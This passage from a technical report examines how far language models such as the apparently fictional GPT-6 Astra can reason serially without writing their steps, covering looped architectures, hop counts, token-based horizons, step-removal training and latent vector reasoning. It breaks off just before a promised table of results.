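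Studies of smaller looped models support the idea that repetition helps a model use its knowledge. Raschka describes 2025 experiments in which looping barely changed how much information a network could store but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. Astra's gains fit this pattern. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found much higher scores on tasks that need serial reasoning, including puzzles and chains of lookups. The facts for those lookups were in the prompt, where any layer could read them, so the improvement on lookups cannot come from a second chance to retrieve stored facts, but it might come from greater depth.

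Greater depth alone may have a large effect. The post on Astra's architecture, drawing on the no-CoT tests by Ward and colleagues, reports that models with about 1.3 times as many layers had twice the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. At that rate of increase, twice the layers would mean about six times the horizon. The post expresses little confidence in the exact number, because the models also differed in other ways, and says extra loops would probably help less than extra layers.

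Another possibility is that Astra is simply a better model. Raschka attributes its success mainly to improved training methods and data, and thinks The Information overestimated the contribution of looping. He also cites an experiment in which looped models needed an estimated 7–18% less training than ordinary models to reach the same performance, with roughly equal computation per token. That is a modest benefit for such a large change in hop count, unless looping helps much more with serial problems than with other problems.

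The comparison with GPT-4 also suggests that depth only partly determines how many hops a model can make. GPT-4 scored under 10% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions. If Pachocki's statement is right, Astra has at most twice GPT-4's depth, yet Subramani estimates that Astra can make four or five hops. The two tests used different questions, but if the number of hops grew in proportion to depth, doubling the depth of a model that could not make two hops would still leave it unable to make four.

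Training data could explain a sudden improvement without any change in architecture. When Yao and colleagues doubled the number of training examples and kept the network's depth the same, its accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 5% to 95%. Astra may have been trained on many more texts that combine facts, or on answering without written reasoning. Subramani's questions were newly written, but that doesn't rule out training on the general skill.

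OpenAI could test what looping does directly by running Astra with fewer passes. If accuracy fell much more on questions that require chaining facts together than on recall of single facts, the extra passes would be doing serial work. But a model trained with a fixed number of passes might do worse at everything with fewer, which would make the result hard to interpret. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes. Its score on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight, while its scores in mathematics and programming kept improving.

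Training several models on the same data would be a cleaner test, but would take more compute. One model could have 30 layers that run once, another the same 30 layers run twice, and a third 60 separate layers. If the second and third models both made more hops than the first, and by a similar amount, depth would be the likely cause. If the looped model beat the 60-layer model on chains recalled from memory, but not on chains given in the prompt, the result would support the second-chance explanation.

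To check whether Astra outperforms Sol only because it has learned more facts, outsiders can compare the two models on chains where both have learned every link. They could also test the role of training data by using relations that seldom appear together in text. If Astra's lead disappeared on those chains, familiarity with the combinations would be a better explanation than depth.

### When depth grows with the text

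The calculations so far assume that a model can carry forward the results of a later pass only by writing a token. Looped transformers can break this assumption, depending on how they store their intermediate results.

A transformer stores states at each layer for every token it has processed, and later tokens read them through attention. In a looped model such as Nanbeige, the first and second passes store separate states. When the model processes a new token, each pass reads the states that earlier tokens produced in that same pass. Information never moves from a later pass back to an earlier one, so the depth stays at two passes however long the text becomes.

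Keeping two sets of states takes twice as much memory as keeping one. If a developer keeps only one, the second pass overwrites the states from the first. The model's first pass on the next token then reads states from the previous token's second pass. It adds a further pass, and the token after that can build on the result.

For a model that runs 60 layers twice, the longest chain is 120 layers at the first token, 180 at the second, 240 at the third and 6,060 at the 100th. With separate storage, it would still be 120 at the 100th token. The chain grows only if the model writes the tokens one at a time, but the tokens can be meaningless because the reasoning passes through the stored states. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found similar growth in recurrent networks, an older design in which each token's hidden state feeds into the next. In these networks, the limit on opaque serial depth rises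 in proportion to the length of the text.

There is no public evidence that Astra shares states in this way. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* assumes that Astra passes no more between tokens than an ordinary transformer does. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing states between passes, but their model performed worse, so they released the version with separate storage. Pachocki's statement leaves the question open because he did not specify whether he was measuring depth for one token or for a whole answer. The two are the same in an ordinary transformer, but with shared states the depth for one token could be within a factor of two of GPT-4's while the depth for a whole answer had no fixed limit.

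## Can a forward pass be priced in written tokens?

Researchers can measure a model's unwritten reasoning in tokens, but the result depends heavily on which model writes the solutions and how concisely. Tokens are useful because they apply to almost any task, including mathematics, code and puzzles that do not divide neatly into hops. Ward and colleagues compare a model's immediate answers with another model's written solutions, which measures what the first model can do now. Deng and colleagues instead retrain a model on ever shorter written solutions, so their method measures what it could learn to do.

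### Reading the horizon off a curve

The reasoning-token horizon starts with a reference model that attempts each question in writing. Suppose the reference model makes eight attempts at a logic puzzle. Its shortest attempt takes 250 tokens but gives a wrong answer, and its shortest correct attempt takes 400, so the puzzle's length is 400 tokens. A question that the reference model never solves gets no length, so the scale cannot cover problems beyond that model's ability.

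The tested model then answers many such questions without writing any reasoning. Its invented results are as follows.

| Length of question in tokens | Answered correctly at once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 89% |
| 400 | 67% |
| 1,600 | 33% |
| 6,400 | 11% |

The tester fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from 100% to zero, to success against the logarithm of length. One way to write it is

*A*(*L*) = 1 / (1 + (*L* / *H*)^*β*),

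where *L* is the length of the question, *β* sets how steeply success falls, and *H* is the horizon. When *L* equals *H*, the formula gives 50%. The invented results fit *H* = 800 and *β* = 1. At 400 tokens, for example, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%. The horizon is 800 rather than 1,000 because the logarithm puts the midpoint between 400 and 1,600 one doubling away from each. At a success rate of 80%, the same curve gives only 200 tokens.

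A good fit needs questions that the tested model often gets wrong. In September 2026, researchers fitted this kind of curve to GPT-6 Astra's results, using human working time instead of tokens. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of their 37 benchmarks. The curve was so shallow that adding ten imaginary harder benchmarks, all with a score of zero, cut the estimated horizon to about an eighth of its original value.

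### How the reference model changes the number

If the reference model in the invented example wrote twice as much for every question, the horizon would double to 1,600 tokens, even though the tested model had not changed. Comparisons between tested models would still be valid, because all their horizons would double.

Ratios between horizons would change if the extra wordiness grew with difficulty. Suppose a second reference model writes as much as the first on the 100-token questions, twice as much on the 400-token questions and four times as much on the 1,600-token questions. If the increase is smooth between those points, a horizon of 800 tokens becomes about 2,260, and a horizon of 1,600 becomes 6,400. A tested model that looked twice as capable as another now looks 2.8 times as capable. Any rate of progress stated in tokens would also depend on the choice of reference model.

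Real models vary enough for this to matter. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) gave five models the same mathematics questions with 31 different instructions. The table shows some results on 500 difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro.

| Instruction | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: average tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: average tokens |
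|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the final answer | 42% | 10 | 48% | 8 |
| Think step by step | 81% | 586 | 81% | 324 |
| Be concise | 80% | 415 | 78% | 227 |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79% | 222 | 77% | 130 |
| Do not use proper grammar | 79% | 189 | 77% | 173 |

Telling GPT-4o to ignore grammar shortened its answers by two-thirds and lowered its accuracy by two percentage points. When both models reasoned step by step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched GPT-4o's accuracy with 45% fewer tokens. These figures are averages over all attempts. The horizon uses the shortest successful attempt, which removes some of the padding, but all eight attempts by a wordy model may be wordy. On a multiple-choice question, one of the eight may also stop early and guess correctly, which would give a hard question a short length.

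Much of the surplus is not useful reasoning. *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares GPT-4o mini's solutions with the shortest ones that a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, produced under careful prompting. GPT-4o mini used 148 tokens on a problem about marbles that o3 solved in 35, and 181 on a problem about a discount that o3 solved in 46. The paper attributes the difference to repetition and redundancy.

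Models also write long solutions to problems they can solve without writing anything. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o did this on the MMLU-Pro questions, although it wrote less on them than on harder ones. If a reference model writes 200 tokens for a question it could have answered at once, a tested model that answers the same question still gets credit for replacing 200 tokens of reasoning.

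### The fewest tokens a problem needs

One remedy is to measure each question by the fewest tokens a correct solution needs. Lee and colleagues call this number the question's token complexity. They propose that for a question *i* and a model *π* there is a threshold *τ*, and the model answers correctly if and only if its response has at least *τ* tokens. The wording should make little difference, as long as the response is a reasonable attempt and not, say, 100 blank spaces.

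To estimate *τ*, the researchers compared the lengths of a model's 31 responses to a question and chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. On one competition problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cut-off was about 53 tokens, and it misclassified only two of the 31 responses. Across all the models and question sets, the cut-offs classified 90–97% of responses correctly. That figure is somewhat inflated, because each cut-off was fitted to the same responses it classified, and a question that a model always gets right fits perfectly however long the responses are.

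Token complexity does remove most of the padding, as the results on GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, show.

| Model | Average tokens, thinking step by step | Average estimated minimum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 266 | 24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 292 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 212 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 195 | 27 |

But using estimated minimums makes the choice of reference model matter more. Replacing Haiku with Sonnet would lower the token counts for these questions by only 6% with ordinary step-by-step solutions, but by more than half with estimated minimums. Part of that gap may be unrelated to reasoning, because the counts include the final answer. On the MMLU-Pro questions, Haiku used about 19 tokens to give only a final answer, and Sonnet used about 8.

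The averages can also mislead on harder questions, because a question the model never solves adds nothing to its total. Llama 3.3 70B's average minimum on MMLU-Pro was 75 tokens and GPT-4o's was 121, but Llama got fewer questions right. A tester could avoid this problem by using each question's threshold, though finding it takes dozens of responses. Lee and colleagues studied only mathematics, and they note that retraining a model might lower its thresholds further.

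Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, look for minimum token counts that do not depend on a particular reference model. They analyse an idealised language model that can carry only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of earlier tokens past any point in its text, however long the text is. Each written token lets the model carry a little more across.

They prove that three problems need a number of written tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. The problems are deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains more ones than zeros, finding two numbers in a list that, added to the last number, make a multiple of a given number, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. But if each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to read, *k* tokens are enough to follow *k* of these pointers, however long the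 list is.

Tokens and steps agree reasonably well for hops, but not for counting ones. The idealised model needs tokens in proportion to the length of the string, while a network that adds in pairs could count the ones in 101 digits in seven rounds. A long written solution may therefore mean that a problem has a lot of information to combine, rather than many steps in a row.

The proofs also concern how the minimum number of tokens grows, so they do not give the number needed for an individual benchmark question. Real models do not stay near the minimum either. On problems with 101 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000–9,000 tokens both to compare ones with zeros and to find matching numbers. GPT-5.2 found matching numbers almost perfectly at the same size when Tomlinson and colleagues turned off its internal reasoning and told it to use 200 words. But when they told it to use its visible answer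 to count the ones, it often refused to go digit by digit or jumped to a wrong total. A reference model may therefore fail to use a short method even when the tester has described it.

### Deleting the written steps

Step-by-step removal needs no reference model, because the researcher counts how many of a model's own reasoning tokens can be removed during training before its accuracy falls. In the original experiments, GPT-2 Small learned to do nine-digit multiplication without any of the 246 tokens of working. With 11-digit numbers, it still needed some of the working, but with part of it removed, the model got more than 70% of answers right and ran four times as fast as with all of it.

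A failure with this method is weak evidence about the network's limits. Deng and colleagues trained two models on nine-digit multiplication, changing only the random seed, and one learned to answer directly while the other failed. On seven-digit multiplication, even with the best version of the method, accuracy dropped to zero for a time before recovering. Deleting tokens from the end of the solution instead of the beginning worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that a network can spread the work of the early tokens across all the positions in the question, whereas the work of the late tokens has to fit into the few positions just before the answer. The number of tokens a model learns to do without is therefore a lower bound on the number it could do without, and a different deletion schedule might raise it.

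Later results outside arithmetic are weaker. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) applied step removal to small Qwen2.5 models. On GSM8K, the retrained model scored 34.0%, compared with 34.1% for a model trained only on questions and answers and 60.5% for one that wrote its reasoning. Removal raised the direct-answer score from 32% to 36% on one set of two-hop questions and lowered it from 33% to 29% on another.

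The method is sensitive to its settings, and these researchers mostly used defaults from existing code, so better tuning might have helped. But the original experiments also gave disappointing results with Microsoft's Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. It scored 74% on GSM8K with written reasoning, 31% after that reasoning was removed, and 28% when trained to answer directly. Amos and colleagues point to the fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps a model can take without writing.

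### A shorter route to the same answer

GPT-2 Small succeeded at multiplication despite that limit and with only 12 layers, so it either fitted many written steps into each layer or found another method. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues studied this in *Learning through Internalization* (2026) with a simpler task, keeping a running total that restarts from zero whenever it reaches a number *n*. With *n* = 7 and the inputs 5, 6, 3 and 4, a written solution lists the totals 5, 4, 0 and 4.

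Researchers trained small transformers on sequences of 15 to 25 inputs. Models trained only on inputs and final totals failed. Models that wrote every intermediate total succeeded, and many continued to score above 95% after the researchers removed all the intermediate totals. Results were nearly all-or-nothing, so they ran each setting 30 times and reported how many runs succeeded.

Removing the written steps could succeed even in one-layer networks, which cannot give each of 25 dependent steps its own layer. When the researchers kept the number of parameters roughly constant, widening the network helped more than adding layers, and 25-layer networks did poorly. If each deleted step had moved into its own layer, the deeper networks should have done better.

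A shorter method is easy to find for this task. The network can add all the inputs at once and take the remainder at the end. In the example, the sum is 18, and dividing by 7 leaves 4. But the network then has to learn remainders for much larger sums than appeared in the written version. Tsilivis and colleagues found that accuracy on sequences with unusually high or low sums fell as they removed more steps. Models that wrote their steps lost very little accuracy on the same sequences. A tester who measured only familiar inputs would credit the network with 25 steps that it had replaced with a method that works on a narrower range of inputs.

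Removal also failed more often when *n* was a prime number. The researchers suggest that networks can split other totals into smaller ones. For example, a network can track a total that restarts at 12 as one that restarts at 3 and another that restarts at 4. They prove that this allows a narrower network. Splitting can't be the whole explanation, because 16 does not split this way and was still easier for models than 11 or 13.

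### Models that reason in vectors

Some researchers train models to produce vectors in place of words. In a 2024 method called Coconut, the network feeds its last-layer vector back in as its next input without converting it into a token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes the usual convention, in which *k* of these vectors replace *k* tokens of written reasoning. Each vector goes through all the layers, so *k* vectors require *k* further passes rather than one.

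The convention counts positions and does not measure how much reasoning they contain. A vector could in principle do more than a token, because it can represent several possible next steps at once, but it could also do nothing useful. When Amos and colleagues trained Coconut on GSM8K, it scored 32.7%, slightly below the model that answered directly.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, looked inside a related system called CODI. CODI trains one network both to write out its steps and to answer after producing a fixed number of vectors instead. When the network uses vectors, training pushes its internal state just before the answer towards the state it reaches when it writes out the steps. Liang and Pan used small networks with three layers and six vectors.

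The task starts with a number. Each step multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 7, 4 and 9, the first step gives 7 × 4 + 1 = 29, which is already below 50. The second gives 29 × 9 + 1 = 262, which leaves a remainder of 12. This is a two-hop problem, and 29 is the intermediate result.

On problems of this length, CODI did follow the original steps. The researchers could read the intermediate result at all six vector positions. When they stopped the answer position from reading those positions and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. They also changed the second input to make CODI answer incorrectly, then copied in internal states from a correct run. This restored most or all of the correct answers when they copied the states at the start of the vector sequence, but none when they copied them at the later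 positions. The last vectors contributed little here, so the six vectors can't be counted as six steps.

On three-hop problems, the researchers could read both intermediate results. On problems with four to 31 hops, they could usually read only the last one or two. Giving CODI anywhere from one to 20 vectors did not change this. CODI may have computed results that the researchers could not read, but nothing suggests that it worked through all 31 steps in order.

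The task makes it possible to skip some hops. If an input is 10, multiplying by it and adding 1 can leave only 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41 modulo 50, so most of what came before no longer matters. About 59% of the possible inputs discard some information like this because they share a factor with 50, and the chance that none of the last five inputs does is about 1%. The answer to a 31-hop problem therefore often depends mainly on the last few inputs and a rough summary of the earlier ones.

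Liang and Pan reached this explanation after replacing 50 with primes such as 41, for which no input loses information. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the intermediate results were no longer readable. To test the explanation, they built a second task from arbitrary lookup tables, which let them set how much information each step lost, and found the same pattern. The results for primes in the running-total experiments need a different explanation, because adding a number to a total never loses information.

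A network doesn't always use the intermediate results that researchers can read from it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) points out that a model may take its answer straight from the prompt, or compute it before producing any vectors. Earlier studies disrupted the vectors and found that the model still performed well, but this cannot show whether the model had been unable to use them or had switched to another way of reaching the answer. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai et al., 2026) addresses part of the problem by changing one vector at a time in Coconut and CODI to find which ones a correct answer depends on.

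### Present and trainable ability

GPT-2 Small got no nine-digit multiplication problems right without step-removal training and nearly all of them right with it. A short reasoning-token horizon is therefore not evidence that a network of that size and depth could not do better, and a developer could lengthen the horizon by training the model to answer directly.

The gain from step removal applies to the task the researchers trained GPT-2 Small on, so it isn't a general measure of how many tokens the model can do without. The running-total experiments suggest that even within one task the skill may not extend to unusual inputs. Step removal also requires worked solutions and the ability to retrain the model. Outsiders usually can't retrain the most capable systems, but they can measure a horizon from a model's answers alone.

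A single model could in principle serve for both measurements. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers on a mixture of full, partial and missing solutions to the running-total task. Each example included a hint about the answer's length, so the same model could answer immediately or write out every step. A tester could measure such a model's unwritten work in its own tokens, without a separate reference model, but the number would still depend on how much the model wrote for each step.

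## Is a step the same size in every task?

Steps are not the same size in every task. Claude Opus 4 beats Opus 4.5 at chaining remembered facts but loses to it at arithmetic, which could not happen if both tasks measured the same kind of step. Steps may be closer to equal within one kind of task, but existing tests are too small or too uneven to show whether they are.

### What a common unit requires

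Length has a unit partly because the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths. Measurement theorists call this joining operation concatenation. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists it, along with ordering, among the structures that the classical theory uses to build a scale. Hop counts add trivially, since a two-hop chain joined to a three-hop chain has five hops, but the difficulty of the two chains may not add in the same way.

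A step count could serve as a common unit if three things were true. First, an extra step would have to make a question harder by the same amount wherever it came in the chain. Second, models would have to rank in the same order on every task, so that a model that could do more lookups than another could also do more arithmetic. Third, the relative difficulty of different kinds of step would have to be similar across models. If recalling one fact in a chain is as hard for one model as three lookups in a table, it should be about as hard as three lookups for other models.

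Whether each extra step makes a question harder by the same amount depends on the scale. Suppose a model gets 94% of one-step questions right, 80% of two-step questions and 50% of three-step questions. Its score falls by 14 percentage points and then by 30, so the third step looks about twice as large as the second. But its odds, meaning right answers per wrong answer, fall from about 16 to 4 to 1. Each extra step divides the odds by about four, so on this scale the steps are about equal.

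*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that psychologists who measure intelligence have long had trouble putting different abilities on a common scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a related dispute that applies directly to steps. Some researchers think we can meaningfully say that one student's odds of answering a kind of question are twice another's. Others reply that a statistical model of ability fits the answers equally well if its scale is stretched in any way that keeps the students in the same order. If the second group is right, nobody can show that two steps are equal without first choosing a scale. The order of two models on a task would still be the same on any of these scales.

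### Removing hops from one question

The best data on single hops come from Subramani, who asked GPT-6 Astra four versions of one question. The full version goes from Albert Einstein's birth city, through a river, a capital and an airport's namesake, to a chemical element. The three shorter versions start later in the chain, at Ulm, the Danube and Belgrade.

Astra answered the full question correctly in 20% of 20 attempts. It was correct in 62% of 50 attempts when told the city, 70% of 50 when told the river, and 100% of 20 when told the capital. The table shows the gain from removing each hop, with approximate 95% intervals in brackets. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a gain of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

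| Removed hop | Change in score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein to his birth city | 20% to 62% | 42 (16 to 59) | 1.8 (0.6 to 3.0) |
| City to river | 62% to 70% | 8 (−10 to 26) | 0.3 (−0.5 to 1.2) |
| River to capital | 70% to 100% | 30 (11 to 44) | 2.9 (0.0 to 5.8) |

A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the last column adds half a right answer and half a wrong one to every count. The figure for the capital is very uncertain because Astra's 20 right answers out of 20 on the Belgrade question are compatible with a true success rate of either 90% or 99%. That hop would be worth 1.3 at 90% and 3.7 at 99%.

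The hops look very unequal, and their ranking depends on the scale. Finding the birth city is the hardest hop when measured in percentage points, while finding the capital is the hardest in log-odds. The river hop is the easiest on both scales, and may have added no difficulty.

These samples are too small to prove that the hops differ. Adding the birth-city hop lowered the score by 34 points more than adding the river hop did, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from just below zero to 69. If each of the three hops succeeded 73% of the time, the expected scores on the longer versions would be 73%, 53% and 39%. The actual scores were 70%, 62% and 20%, and chance alone would produce a mismatch that large roughly one time in ten.

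About 700 attempts at each version would narrow the interval for the river hop to five points either way, but the result would still describe only one chain. We would learn much more about hops in general by testing a few hundred chains in the same nested way, with fewer attempts at each.

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so it is odd that removing that lookup helped so much. The length of the chain may explain this. When the question didn't name the birth city, Astra had to make five lookups and count letters, which may have been slightly more than it could usually manage. Subramani always removed lookups from the front of the chain, so his results can't separate the difficulty of a particular lookup from the effect of adding one more. A tester could separate them by also shortening the question from the other end, for example by asking only for the capital on the river through Einstein's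 birth city.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0%, 4%, 0% and 30% on the same four versions. Telling it the capital raised its score by 30 points, as it did for Astra, but telling it the city or the river made no clear difference. Accuracy can't measure how much an easier hop helps a model that nearly always fails, or how much a harder hop hurts one that always succeeds.

### Equal reliability at every length

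Another way to test for equal steps is to compare scores on chains of different lengths. If each hop succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, accuracy on a chain of *k* hops is

*A*(*k*) = *p*^*k*.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two hops, so *p* would be the square root of 0.60, or 77%. It should then score 0.77 × 0.60, or 46%, on three hops, but it scored 34%. This suggests that the third hop was harder than the first two.

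But the calculation implies that Gemini would get only 77% of single-link questions right. Opus 4.5 got 99.7% right, and Gemini probably does about as well. The hard part seems to be joining one fact to the next, so it may be better to count joins instead of links. A two-hop chain has one join and a three-hop chain has two. If Gemini always gets single facts right and each join succeeds 60% of the time, it should score 36% on three-hop questions, which is very close to its actual score.

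| Model and prompt | Two hops | Three hops, if hops are equal | Three hops, if joins are equal | Three hops, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 46% | 36% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 31% | 21% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 17% | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 7% | 3% | 5% |

The assumption that all joins between hops are the same size fits every row at least as well as the assumption that all hops are the same size, so the shortfall on three hops is weak evidence that later steps are larger. Neither assumption explains Gemini's near-chance score on four hops, which would be 22% with equal joins and 36% with equal hops.

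This evidence is only suggestive, because Greenblatt's three-hop questions differ from his two-hop questions in more than length. Many end with the birthday of a prizewinner, which may be harder to retrieve than the name of a state. The choice of facts can change scores by more than the 12 points by which Gemini fell short. When Greenblatt used more prominent facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%. If every hop is equally hard, that change raises the predicted three-hop score by 20 points, from 17% to 37%.

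Mixing easy and hard questions also distorts the calculation, though in the opposite direction. Suppose every hop succeeds in half of the chains, and only 40% of hops succeed in the other half. The average score is then 58% on two-hop chains and 53% on three-hop chains, while the formula predicts 44% for three hops from the two-hop score. Such a mixture makes long chains look easier than they should, so it cannot explain why Gemini did worse than the formula predicts.

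### Moving the success threshold

The size of a step also affects how much a count depends on the required success rate *r*. With equal, independent hops, the capacity is

*K* = log *r* / log *p*, rounded down.

If each hop succeeds with probability *p* = 90%, the model can make 11 hops at *r* = 30%, six at 50% and two at 80%. Before rounding, the count at 30% is about 5.4 times the count at 80%, whatever the value of *p*. A network with a sharp limit, which solved every chain of up to five hops and none longer, would instead have a count of five at all three rates.

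The measured counts fall between these extremes.

| Test | *r* = 30% | *r* = 50% | *r* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, remembered facts | 3 | 2 | Less than 2 |
| Claude Opus 4, remembered facts | 2 | Less than 2 | Less than 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, tables in the prompt | At least 4 | At least 4 | At least 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the Einstein question | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The row for Astra covers only the lookups, not the letter counting, and is based on a single chain. It shows why Subramani's estimate of four to five hops should include a success rate. Anyone who needed Astra to be right four times out of five on this question would have to stop at two lookups.

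Measures based on time are far more sensitive to the success rate *r*. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* fits a curve to 31 short-answer benchmarks, which gives a horizon of 2.5 hours of human work at a 50% success rate and one minute at 80%. Adding the ten imaginary harder benchmarks changes these figures to 19 minutes and 1.5 minutes. The slope of this second curve implies a horizon of about 86 minutes at 30%. Changing *r* from 50% to 80% divides Astra's horizon by about 150 on the first curve and 12 on the second.

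A commenter on those results argued that Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success rate does not fall along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. Measuring a horizon depends on tasks of the same length being similarly difficult. Some long tasks are easy for Astra and some short ones are very hard, so the curve is nearly flat and a small change in the threshold greatly changes the estimated horizon.

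### When every step is the same operation

Researchers can remove much of this unevenness by designing a task whose steps are identical. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used star-shaped graphs, with several branches of equal length running from a central point. The model receives a scrambled list of the connections and a target, which is the tip of one branch. It has to name the first point on that branch. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the target's branch, and each step is the same search for a neighbouring point.

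A small transformer trained from scratch managed three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 managed seven from examples in its prompt. A model passes at a given depth if it beats guessing by a statistically significant margin with at least one of the five branch counts tested, which is a much lower standard than a 50% success rate. By a similar standard, Gemini 3 Pro's 34% on three remembered hops would count as a capacity of three. GPT-5.4's seven therefore isn't comparable to a hop count at *r* = 50%.

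Even identical steps can lower a model's accuracy by different amounts. When Xu and colleagues trained large models at one depth, the models were nearly perfect up to that depth and then got steadily worse on longer branches. If every step were equally reliable, a model that scored 99% on five steps would score nearly 99% on six, but the steps beyond the training depth were less reliable than those within it.

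The count also depends on how the model learned. Large models trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems could solve some problems of each of those lengths. A tester who used only direct training would conclude that the models couldn't solve six-step problems.

The number of branches matters too. The small transformer solved most three-step problems with up to five branches. With ten, it did not even learn that the answer had to be next to the central point. When trained on greater depths, it learned to pick a neighbouring point but could not tell which one led to the target. Larger models handled ten branches easily but gained only a few steps of depth. Most of what changed between the small model and GPT-4o was the breadth of the search, which a single number would not show even for this very uniform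 task.

### Do models keep their order?

Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's chains of remembered facts, but Opus 4.5 did better on both kinds of mathematics in his *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Opus 4.5 scored 46.2% on arithmetic with five to seven operations, against 42.9% for Opus 4, and 45.2% on competition problems, against 37.0%. Repeating the arithmetic problem ten times raised Opus 4.5's score to 60.4% and Opus 4's to 54.7%, which widened the gap from 3.3 to 5.7 percentage points.

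This reversal is the best evidence against a common unit. If one arithmetic step always equaled the same number of remembered hops, the model that was better at one would also be better at the other. Rescaling can't remove the reversal, because both models took the same questions in each test. The eight-point gap on 907 competition problems is also too large to be sampling error.

A large enough general improvement can still put one model ahead on nearly every task. Astra equalled or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Two of its four losses were by one or two points. The other two were on tests with only 25 and 36 questions, where a few answers can change the result. Rankings across tasks are therefore fairly reliable only when the models are far apart in ability.

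Some apparent reversals between models mean very little. In the two-hop test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the bridge entity was a country (84.5% to 82.6%), and Sonnet scored slightly higher when it was a year (6.7% to 5.7%). The test has only 166 questions with a country as the bridge entity, so a two-point lead there could easily be chance.

### Exchange rates

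Within a single model, it is easy to roughly compare the difficulty of steps in different tasks. Two remembered hops were harder for Opus 4.5 than four table lookups or five to seven arithmetic operations. It got the arithmetic right 60% of the time with repeats. Some of the arithmetic may have run in parallel, so its operations are not directly comparable with links in a chain.

The difference between two kinds of step is sometimes about the same for different models. In the test by Yang and colleagues, using a year instead of a country as the intermediate answer lowered the log-odds of a right answer by about 4.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.5 for GPT-4o. Both tasks require two hops between facts that the model knows. The similar drops suggest that the relative size of these hops could depend partly on the questions rather than the particular model, at least for models of the same generation.

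The pattern does not hold when models differ more. GPT-5.5 solved 14% of the crossword items in its no-CoT tests and 1% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual patterns. Astra, a newer model, solved 24% of the crossword items and 55% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Because the order of difficulty reverses between the two models, no fixed rate can convert performance on one task into performance on the other.

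Tasks could be measured in human working time instead of in steps. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* names time, along with size, as a quantity connected with thinking that has a clear scale. But a minute of human work on one task may be far harder for a model than a minute of human work on another.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a separate horizon for Astra on each benchmark with a usable range of scores. The horizon is about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, and 2.6 hours on a test of judging an AI agent from its actions alone. The second is about 600 times as long as the first, although both estimates are uncertain.

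Chains of remembered facts also look unusually hard for Astra relative to the time they take a person. Subramani thinks that someone who knew all the facts could answer, in under two minutes, the multi-hop questions that Astra often misses. The estimate of Astra's overall horizon is 15 to 40 minutes.

The conversion rates between domains may also change from year to year. Ward and colleagues found that the no-CoT time horizon doubled every 246 days in the fastest-improving domain and every 387 days in the slowest. If both trends continued for three years, the horizon would grow about 22-fold in the fastest domain and about sevenfold in the slowest, so a conversion rate measured at the start would be off by a factor of about three. Ward and colleagues describe the overall trend as roughly robust across domains, and some of this spread may come from having few models and questions in each.

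### A profile of counts

A count can still be useful within one task family. If two models answer the same questions under the same conditions, the one that can follow longer chains at the same success rate is better at that task, even if some hops are harder than others. Subtracting the counts, taking their ratio or applying them to another task is unreliable.

A family can also have a scale on which equal differences mean roughly equal progress. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt wanted to know whether repeating a problem helped some models more than others. Weaker models had larger relative gains, but Opus 4.5 gained slightly more in percentage points. Greenblatt converted the scores into time horizons and counted doublings. Models that could use the repeats fairly consistently gained about 0.4 doublings, which made their time horizons about 1.3 times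 as long. He hoped a doubling would mean about the same thing at any starting point, but his evidence covers only competition mathematics.

A profile of counts is safer than a single number for comparing tasks. It lists each task family in its own row with its success rate, as in the following example from existing results.

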